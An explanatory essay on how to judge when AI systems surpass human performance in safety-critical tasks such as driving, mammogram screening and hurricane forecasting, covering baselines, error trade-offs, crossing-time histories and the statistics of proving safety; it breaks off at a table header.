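# When AI Systems Pass Human Performance in Safety-Critical Tasks

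## What does it mean for a machine to pass human performance at a dangerous task?

A safety-critical task is one in which an error can cause serious injury or death. Examples include driving, reading medical scans, diagnosing patients, landing aircraft and forecasting hurricanes, and machines now do some part of each. Some of these machines are AI systems that learn their rules from large numbers of examples, while older automation, such as the classic autopilot, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Anyone deciding whether to use such a machine wants to know how it compares with the person who would otherwise do the job.

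A crossing is when a system goes from worse than people to better than people on a stated measure, which may take years. Most of the difficulty comes from the choice of measure, because the same system can be better than people on one measure and worse on another at the same time. People who disagree about whether AI has "passed" doctors or drivers are often talking about different measures.

### Measuring the people

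Researchers have to measure human performance before they can say when a system passed it. The result is the human baseline, the figure against which they compare the system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing general-purpose AI, recommends giving a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits tests of general reasoning and, more or less, driving, but not reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast). There, a hospital needs to know how the machine compares with the trained readers it might replace, rather than with the general public.

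The human range at a task runs from beginners to the best experts. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that a single "human average" hides this range and is often based on whoever was easy to recruit. They prefer to place a system within the whole human distribution, which shows when it exceeds typical people but still falls short of the best. The data for this are often missing. For example, poker programs played almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, according to the survey *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, so it is hard to say when they passed an average player.

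Exposure is the amount of activity over which one counts failures, such as miles, flights or patients. A number of crashes means little without it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. It reports 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo. The researchers first had to define "crash" the same way for both groups, because people leave about half of their crashes unreported, while the companies had to log even a scraped undercarriage. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, from all the companies in the data, the researchers judged that only 22% were of the sort a person would normally report to the police.

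A system's operating domain, which engineers call its "operational design domain", is the set of places, conditions and cases in which it is meant to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, gives the example of a truck that collects parts at a sea port and carries them along fixed roads to a warehouse 30 miles away, in daylight only. We could infer little about night driving on ice from a spotless record on that route. The human baseline has to come from the same domain. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for decades, calls it unfair to compare a new robotaxi on good roads in mild weather with a human population that includes twenty-year-old cars, bad roads and storms. This complaint is common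 throughout the field.

### Four crossings

A headline that a machine has beaten doctors or drivers can refer to any of four crossings, and years may separate them.

A machine usually matches human performance on recorded cases first. Researchers take old scans with known outcomes, or rebuild old crashes in a simulator, and compare the machine's answers with what people did at the time. This is cheap, and nobody can get hurt. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammogram-reading AI on the scans of 115,973 women screened by five British services in 2015 and 2016. The AI caught more cancers than the first human reader but raised slightly more false alarms.

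Matching people in a working service is harder, because the machine has to handle every patient who comes in and whatever equipment the clinic now uses. Kelly and colleagues then installed the same AI at 12 London sites, with settings chosen from the older data, and had it read new scans without affecting anyone's care. After about two weeks it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI could still tell cancers from healthy breasts about as well as before, but the mix of scans had changed, so a setting that was sensible for 2016 flagged far too many women in 2023. The team reset it, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human readers' 4.7%.

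Whether a machine can act alone is a separate question. When a radiologist overrules a machine's bad calls, or a driver grabs the wheel, the good results come from the person and the machine together, and they don't show how the machine would have done unsupervised. For driving, the standard scale of who does what comes from SAE International. At Level 0 the person does the driving, and at Level 1 the car automates either steering or speed. At Level 2, which is supervised automation, the car controls both while a person supervises throughout. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must take over on request. At Level 4, which is driverless operation, the car needs no human driver within its operating domain. At Level 5, which does not yet exist, it would need none anywhere. The levels don't measure how well the person or the car does its job, so a Level 4 car can still drive badly.

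Passing human performance can also mean beating people by the margin that a regulator or the public demands. Doing no worse than people may be enough for a machine that saves scarce staff time, but the demand tends to be higher for a robotaxi. Koopman treats "no worse than human drivers per mile", which specialists call positive risk balance, as a starting point. He would add other conditions, such as driving as defensively as a competent commercial driver and not shifting risk onto pedestrians.

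These crossings can happen in different orders. Road deaths are so rare per mile that, as Koopman points out, it can take years of deployment to learn whether a fleet's rate of fatal crashes is as low as that of human drivers. Driverless cars therefore have to drive on their own before anyone can know whether they outperform people on the most important measure.

### Two kinds of error

In medicine, performance has at least two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

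Take an invented clinic with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease.

| | Doctor | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found, of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Sick patients missed | 20 | 10 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged, of 900 | 45 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Correct answers, of 1,000 | 935 | 900 |

The machine has passed the doctor in sensitivity but gives fewer correct answers overall. It finds 10 more sick patients but raises 45 more false alarms, so it is better only for someone who thinks a missed case is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Nearly everyone would agree to that for a fast-moving cancer, but they might not for a mild condition whose follow-up test carries its own risks.

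The number of extra false alarms for each additional sick patient found also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 are sick, which is closer to the rate in screening, and that the sensitivities and specificities stay the same. The machine now finds one more sick patient but raises about 50 more false alarms.

Most such machines produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a patient is flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. To find out whether the machine in the table is better than the doctor at telling sick from healthy, or just has a looser cut-off, we can raise its cut-off until it wrongly flags 45 healthy patients, as the doctor does. If it still finds 84 of the sick patients, it is better than the doctor, but if it finds 76, its apparent advantage came from the looser cut-off.

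The trade-off was milder in the British study than in the invented clinic. Per 1,000 women, the AI detected 9.33 cancers and the first reader 7.54, but the AI would have recalled about 65 women for further tests, compared with about 55 for the reader. Kelly and colleagues judged specificity by non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 5%. The AI's specificity was 94.3% and the reader's 95.2%, so the AI was slightly worse and still passed. This is a legitimate test, but "non-inferior" does not mean "as good", and reports of such trials tend to blur the difference.

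### Which human?

Even after weighing the errors and counting the exposure, "safer than a human driver" is ambiguous. Koopman (2024) asks on a slide, "But which human driver?" According to the slide, alcohol and other impairment account for 28% of road deaths, speed for 26%, distraction for 9% and drowsiness for 2%. The average driver's record includes deaths from all these causes. A machine that cannot drink or doze could therefore beat that average and still drive worse than most sober people on an ordinary afternoon.

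Waymo moved away from the average driver as a benchmark early. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company proposed a "nominal safe driver" instead, on the ground that comparing its system only with drivers at their worst was not enough. Two years later it had modeled such a driver, one who is unimpaired and always watching the developing conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) says this driver "simply does not exist in the human population". The company's engineers tested the model and the Waymo system in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with each in the role of the vehicle that has to respond. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%.

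The model driver is a harder standard to beat than the average driver, though Waymo built both the model and the car being tested against it. Engineers can also adjust the standard by changing the response time they assume for the model driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) likens one such adjustment to choosing a different percentile of the human population.

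Reaction time is only part of driving well. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. Waymo argued that a human driver would have hit the child harder, and *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, accepts that this is almost certainly true. But the essay also applies Koopman's standard of the "careful and competent" driver, a phrase also used in law. Such a driver would have slowed down on seeing the double-parked cars and the crossing guard, before any child appeared. The crash may well count as a failure by that standard, even though it counts as a success when the car is compared with the average driver.

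The careful-driver standard is harder to apply than it seems. Two good professionals will pass the same school at different speeds, and someone who applies the standard only after a crash can use it to fault any machine. Changing Lanes accepts this objection for driving in general but rejects it for the school run, where the cues are clear in advance. The higher standard also has a downside. If a machine that already drives better than the average person has to wait until it meets that standard, people, some of them drunk, will drive those miles instead.

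In medicine, the human benchmark may be a team rather than one person. European screening programmes commonly have two people read each mammogram, whereas American clinics mostly use one. *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) reports a Dutch study of 42,236 examinations in which an AI alone had a sensitivity of 48.6%, above one radiologist (46.9%) but below two (51.7%). One radiologist together with the AI reached 60.2%, with somewhat more false alarms than one or two radiologists without it. A clinic considering replacing its only reader should compare the AI alone with one radiologist, while a clinic considering replacing the second of two readers should compare one radiologist and the AI with two radiologists.

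A hypothetical group of 100 drivers, who all drive the same distance, shows how much the choice of benchmark can change the date when a machine passes human performance.

| Drivers | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 10 who are drunk, reckless or exhausted | 20 |
| 25 who are new to driving or often on the phone | 6 |
| 35 ordinary drivers | 3 |
| 20 careful drivers | 2 |
| 10 exceptional drivers | 0.5 |

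The average is 5 crashes per million miles, and 65 of the 100 drivers do better than that, since the worst ten account for two-fifths of all the crashes. A machine that starts at 16 crashes per million miles and halves its rate every two years would pass the average after 3.4 years, the ordinary driver after 4.8, the careful driver after 6 and the exceptional driver after 10. A regulator who insisted on a fifth of the average rate would wait 8 years. The time between passing two benchmarks is the halving time multiplied by the number of halvings between them, so slower progress lengthens every gap. If halving took five years, the machine would need almost 17 years to get from the average rate to the exceptional driver's.

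### When people wrote the answer key

All of these comparisons assume that the reference standard, meaning the answers scorers treat as correct, is right. In driving, the standard comes mostly from events, such as whether the car crashed. In medicine, it often comes from people's judgments, which limits how high a machine can score.

Suppose a panel of radiologists reads 1,000 scans that contain 10 cancers. The panel finds 7, and its verdicts become the answer key. A machine finds the same 7 and 2 more. The panel gets full marks because it wrote the key, while the machine's 2 extra finds count as false alarms. No machine can beat the panel under this key. The Dutch researchers faced a similar problem. In *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*, a statement from Radboudumc, the university hospital that led the study, doctoral researcher Suzanne van Winkel explains that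 the team scores a tumour that only the AI detects as a false positive, and that such a tumour often shows up in a later scan.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a way to compare a machine with people without a better answer key. It separates the machine's agreement with people from its true accuracy, which nobody observes, and puts limits on the true accuracy. If two annotators are each right with probability *p*, and one being right makes it no less likely that the other is, then both are right at least *p*² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so their rate of agreement is at least *p*², and *p* is at most the square root of that rate. If pairs drawn from a large panel agree on 72% of cases, for example, the average member is right at most 85% of the time. If a machine matches the panel's majority vote on 88% of cases, its true accuracy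 is at least 88%, so it has passed the average member even though nobody knows the true answers.

The last step of the proof also assumes that, where the majority is wrong, the machine is right more often than it makes the same mistake. This is a strong assumption in medicine. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the machine must be right in more than half of the cases the panel got wrong, but a machine trained on the same people's labels will tend to have learned their mistakes too. And the proof compares the machine only with the average annotator, not with the best expert or the team.

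Having a new panel relabel the test data may not help either. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 secondary-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the public database's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then had one radiologist and two trainees grade the images again. The panel placed 23 of the 50 images in a doubtful middle grade, and on the remaining 27 the gain shrank to 2.4 percentage points and was no longer significant. The smaller number of images may partly explain that change. The new panel's grades were also an unreliable standard, because its members' independent grades agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

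Following patients over time can settle whether a machine has outperformed human readers. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers found at the original screening, their AI had a sensitivity of 91.3%. Human readers had found all of those cancers, so the count could include cancers the AI missed but none that the readers missed. When the researchers added 39 months of later diagnoses, including cancers that surfaced between screenings, the AI's sensitivity fell to 54.1%, which was higher than the first reader's 43.7%.

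Outcomes take years to arrive and must also be interpreted carefully. A woman whom the AI flagged may later develop a cancer elsewhere in the breast, in which case the flag was right only by chance. Kelly and colleagues found that, among the flagged cancers that surfaced between screenings, the AI had marked the correct breast in 88% and the precise spot in 58%.

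## How long have machines taken to cross the human range?

The research group AI Impacts has tried to measure how long machines take to cross the human range. For each task, it looked for the year a machine first matched a human beginner and the year one first beat the best humans, then counted the years between. AI Impacts (2020) published five of these histories, four of them about games.

| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years between |
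|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game of war and strategy) | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Naming what is in a photograph (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

None of these tasks puts lives at risk. Researchers start with games because games have scores and long records. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists only one medical task, detecting diabetic eye disease, where machines took about ten years to cross the human range.

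### How good are the dates?

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to go from beginner level to above the top human rating. Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and are used to predict who will beat whom. A beginner has about 800, and the highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2,902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, while the top human rating was 2,851. The evidence for the start date is much weaker. It is a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a machine at about 800 in 1957 and gives no source. A second unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. AI Impacts chose the later date so that any mistake would make the human range look too narrow rather than too wide.

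Early Go programs did not enter tournaments, so they had no ratings. Grace (2020) concludes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that machines had passed beginners by 1987, based on informed guesses, including some by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program. The date when machines passed the best human player is also an inference. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, won a three-game match against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but three games are too few to show who was stronger. However, a version from that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could have won even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should have won more than half. This assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to another, which is usually roughly true.

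The draughts dates come mostly from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) notes several discrepancies in that source. AI Impacts' researchers are confident only that a program had reached beginner level before 1961, in which case the crossing would still have taken more than 33 years.

Both StarCraft dates are open to dispute. The start date is 1998, when the game went on sale with a built-in computer opponent that AI Impacts counts as beginner level. However, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) notes that this opponent had information hidden from human players. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) mostly agrees with the many observers who attributed the wins to faster and more accurate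 control than any human could manage. A fair start date would be later than 1998 and a fair end date might be later than 2018, so the errors partly cancel when calculating the time between them.

I would trust the three-year figure for ImageNet least as a measure of the whole human range, though people who expect fast crossings would most like to use it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the task allows five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its "untrained human" on five people, the researchers and some friends, whose median score was 81%. Its "trained human" was the better of two annotators who had studied the categories, with an error rate of 5.1%. Hardly anyone practises this task, so nobody knows how well a really gifted person would do. The machines' error rate fell from 15.3%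 in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015, which is a real improvement, but they might have taken longer to pass a human champion.

None of this would shorten a crossing from decades to months. For example, if the chess start date moved by ten years, the crossing would still have taken about 40 years or more.

### Should the crossing have been quick?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about advanced AI, expects machines to cross the human range very quickly. Scott Alexander's essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, sets out the argument. By most objective measures, such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution in between, a mouse is very far from a chimpanzee and an ordinary person is right next to Einstein, although people tend to picture all four as evenly spaced. A machine that needed decades to reach the ordinary person's level might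 therefore pass Einstein a day later.

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that chess programs beat steadily better players for about four decades, that backgammon programs took about two decades to cross the human range, and that translation and driving also seemed to be progressing gradually. Grace concedes that board games are similar enough that they could all be exceptions. Machines that crossed the human range in years rather than decades mostly did so on easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic.

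Programs crossed the human range in Go either slowly or quickly, depending on where one starts counting. They spent about three decades at amateur level, then crossed the professional part of the range in 20 months. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional without a handicap, and by May 2017 AlphaGo had beaten the top-ranked player. The professional part matters most in safety-critical tasks, because airlines and hospitals don't hire beginners. The long durations in the table therefore overstate the time between a machine matching a weak professional and one beating the best.

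Alexander found Grace's data convincing and tried several ways to reconcile them with Yudkowsky's argument. One of them, Grace's own, is that harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people will vary a good deal in ability however hard it was for evolution to design the brain. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but an engineer learns little from that about how to make it better. Alexander objects that this explains why people differ, but not why the differences should look large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

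Another possibility is that human brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander compares them to a powerful gaming computer on which a child is only allowed to play Minecraft, and so has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. If so, the weakest human players may be almost as bad as it is possible to be. That would fit the chess history well, since the first complete program seems to have played at beginner level straight away. But the explanation fits driving badly. Brains evolved to recognise objects and move among them, yet Alexander's impression at the time was that self-driving cars had stalled between the worst and best human drivers.

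Alexander also suggests that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which keeps its average within the human range for years. A car, for example, can have excellent reflexes but cope poorly with ice. Selection may explain why the average lands among human scores so often. A reader replied under the essay that people only stage contests when both sides have a chance, so nobody races a person against a computer at spreadsheet calculations. That seems right, and it means that any list of crossings leaves out many tasks at which machines surpassed people immediately.

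Alexander finally suggests that the human range really is enormous, and that Einstein may be as far from an ordinary person as that person is from a mouse. This would explain why machines have taken so long to cross the range, but Alexander finds the idea shocking and has only rough evidence for it, from brain sizes. It would also mean that intelligence increased very quickly once a working design had evolved, so engineers might be able to increase it quickly too.

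### Money, computing power and speed

Durations in years also depend on how hard people were trying. Grace estimates that a chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles in power. Chess programs rose from 800 to Rybka's 2,902 in 49 years, an average of 43 points a year. If a rich company had suddenly given a program a thousand times more computing power, about ten doublings, the program would have gained 300 to 600 points, the equivalent of 7 to 14 years of ordinary progress. Sudden investment can therefore shorten a crossing without any new idea, and machines may take a long time to cross the human range on a task that attracts little money.

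Other kinds of AI may also gain more from each doubling of hardware. Grace estimated very roughly, from the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, that a human brain would gain about 300 Elo points per doubling in size. At that rate, going from beginner to champion would take 7 doublings, while chess programs would have needed 35 to 70 from hardware alone. Each step in the calculation is shaky, as Grace says, but the estimate shows how a general system could cross the human range quickly even though chess programs did not.

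Some recent progress has been very fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Unlike the chess history, these scores don't show when the models passed a weak human player and when they passed a strong one. The 30-point gap between setups also means that the date of a crossing can depend on the setup used to test the model.

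### Why dependable performance comes later

The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess play by machines to 2006, the year used in the table, because winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating.

The evaluation group METR measures this lag in general-purpose AI. It times how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* presents task length as a possible benchmark with more real-world meaning than a test score.

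Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 48-minute tasks, and both lengths double every six months. The 80% length has to grow fivefold to reach four hours, which takes 2.3 doublings, so it would get there about 14 months after the 50% length did.

A success rate of 80% is too low for landing aircraft. Estimating how long a task can be at higher success rates requires a curve that links success to task length. One common curve sets the odds of success at (*L*/*t*)^*k*, where *t* is the length of the task, *L* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls. An 80% success rate, or odds of 4 to 1, at a fifth of *L* gives a *k* of about 0.86. For 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, the task must be about 207 times shorter than *L*, or roughly 70 seconds. On this curve, going from 50% to 99% success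 on four-hour tasks would take almost four years, and reaching 99.9% would take almost six. Real failures may not follow the curve at such high success rates, and better training could make it steeper or shallower. Still, a demonstration that works half the time can easily come years before a system that hardly ever fails.

### Hurricane forecasts, scored every season

Hurricane forecasting is a safety-critical task in which forecasts are publicly scored. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position and wind speed of each storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, its staff produce a "best track" for each storm, a smoothed reconstruction of its path and strength. *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines track error as the distance between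 the forecast position and the best-track position, and intensity error as the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the NHC compares people and models only on identical sets of forecasts. It also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple formula based on past storms and the storm's current motion. For 48-hour Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the formula missed by an average of 190.6 nautical miles and the official forecast by 53.4, a skill of 72%. Many models finish running after the forecaster's deadline, so the scorers use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

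The NHC first used the new AI models in its live work in the 2025 season. These are the average track errors, in nautical miles, for the official forecast and Google DeepMind's model.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
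| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the model's error was 18% smaller at three days, but it had no advantage at five. In the eastern Pacific, it had no advantage on the first day, but its error was 22% smaller at five days. The five-day samples are small: 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and many of those forecasts are for the same few storms. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five eastern Pacific ones, because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

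That year, the forecasters set accuracy records for Pacific storm tracks from one to five days ahead, although the storms there were somewhat easier to predict than usual. They had set Atlantic records at every lead time the year before, according to Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) in *Forecast Verification Report, 2024 Hurricane Season*.

The human baseline also relied partly on machines. NHC specialists look at many models before they write a forecast, and in 2025 these came to include DeepMind's. The table therefore compares DeepMind's model alone with people who could often see its forecast. They would have done better on most tracks by copying it, but they had little reason to do so in its first season, when nobody knew how far to trust it and some AI models' forecasts did not always arrive on time.

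People did better than DeepMind's model at predicting intensity. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast beat the model at every lead time. At three days, its average error was 10.5 knots, compared with 12.9 for the model. In the Atlantic, the two were about level, though the forecasters were ahead at 12 hours and at five days. A machine can evidently pass people at predicting a storm's path before it passes them at predicting its strength.

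DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks grew in 2026. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry for Local 10, gives preliminary scores through 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. The model's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days, and its intensity errors were about the same. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead on track by mid-October. It had also predicted Hurricane Isaias's landfall in Florida to within a few hours, three days in advance.

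A single season could make a model look better than it is, and this season's storms were unevenly split between the two basins. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts 10 named storms in the Atlantic, only one of which became a hurricane. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. Still, two seasons in a row are better evidence than most claimed crossings have.

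DeepMind's August 2026 paper in *Nature* compares its AI with other models, so the evidence that the AI beat human forecasters comes from the seasonal scores. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's account of the paper, describes tests on storms from 2023 and 2024 in which the AI's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The company equates this to about a decade of progress. The paper's co-authors include John Cangialosi, who leads the NHC's verification report, and James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the 2026 scores. Their ties to both the paper and the scoring are less worrying because the scoring formulas are fixed, which leaves little room for judgment, and the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) publishes the official forecasts' individual errors back to 1970 for download.

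### Why people still issue the forecast

The NHC has no plan to replace its forecasters with AI. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett answers "no" when asked whether AI will replace the forecaster, and says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. The NHC's own tables contradict his claim about skill for 2025 track forecasts. He has stronger reasons in that no model is perfect and that someone has to make sense of the conflicting output and explain the risk to the public.

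Steadiness is a stronger argument for keeping a person in charge. A model's predicted landfall may shift every six hours, while officials need days to evacuate a coast and can't keep reversing the order. NHC forecasters therefore move their track gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, shows the trade-off. DeepMind's model had a much smaller average track error, but its forecasts jumped around, and Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error doesn't capture this. A programmer could smooth the model's output too, though, so steadiness is a better reason not to publish raw forecasts than to keep a person in charge.

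The forecaster also has information that the model lacks. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. This may matter most when a storm strengthens suddenly. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 caught more cases of rapid strengthening than the models in their comparison, though most of those models predate the new AI.

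Forecasting the track is only part of the NHC's job. It also forecasts how far the damaging winds extend, and it issues watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds or storm surge should arrive and warnings about 36 hours before. A slide in Cangialosi's *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do* shows DeepMind's forecast for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in 2025, with the question "Is this enough information to make decisions from?" For now the NHC uses the model as one source of guidance among several. In 2026 it added DeepMind's forecasts to some of the model blends its specialists consult.

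## How much evidence does it take to show that a machine has passed people?

Forecasters can score a hurricane model in one season because every forecast has an error to measure. Most failures in safety-critical tasks are much rarer. Even a self-driving car that is several times as dangerous as the average human driver can go years without killing anyone. The evidence needed to distinguish it from a safer car depends mainly on how often the harm occurs and how large the difference in risk is.

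### The rule of three

Suppose a machine does a task *n* times without failing. If it fails with probability *p* each time, and one try doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound on the failure rate, called the 95% bound, is the largest *p* that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. An AI that finds all 50 cancers in a test set might therefore still miss up to 6% of cancers.

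The 3 in the formula corresponds to 95% confidence, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. ISO 21448, a car-industry standard for hazards that arise even when no part is broken, uses the same formula in an example with 67% confidence. The standard sets no minimum confidence level, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Moving from 67% to 99% more than quadruples the distance a company has to drive.

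One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. But the testers have to decide beforehand how many failures they will allow. If they extend a failed test until the bound is low enough, they give a bad machine extra chances to pass.

### RAND's mileage figures

The best-known use of this rule is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research institute RAND. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

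Driving 275 million miles without a death is a hard test to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, on average, and would pass only 5% of the time. A car 20% safer would pass 9% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74%.

Since real cars will have some deaths, Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles of driving it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Chance makes a count of rare events vary by roughly its square root. A count of 96 deaths varies by about 10, and the usual 95% range extends about twice that in each direction, or 20% of the count. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. Halving the error would take four times as many deaths.

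Proving a modest improvement takes even more miles. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human rate, 5 billion miles give an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion give an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles. The 275 million figure is much smaller because it assumes no deaths over that distance.

On a mailing list about system safety, software engineer Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied in the same thread that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can prove before mass use, when it has only a test fleet. A large fleet provides the evidence sooner, but the public has to share the road with it before that evidence is in.

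The human death rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the 2022 rate, 224 million miles without a death would be enough evidence, even though the cars would be no safer.

### Comparing two rates

Injury crashes are far more common than deaths. Take an invented human rate of 4 injury crashes per million miles, and a machine whose true rate is lower, at *r*. Over *n* million miles, people would have 4*n* crashes and the machine would have *rn*, give or take the square root of each. To be convincing at the 95% level, the machine's count must be at least 1.645 × √(4*n*) below 4*n*. To have an 80% chance of getting there, the machine's expected count must be lower again by 0.842 × √(*rn*). Solving for *n* gives

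*n* = (1.645√4 + 0.842√*r*)² / (4 − *r*)².

With an 80% reduction, *r* is 0.8 and *n* is 1.6 million miles. People would have about six crashes over that distance, and the machine passes if it has two or fewer. With a 10% reduction, *r* is 3.6 and *n* is about 150 million miles. That is over 90 times as far, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates. The same formula works for deaths.

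| True reduction | Miles needed: injury crashes (invented rate) | Miles needed: deaths (2013 rate) |
|---|---|---|
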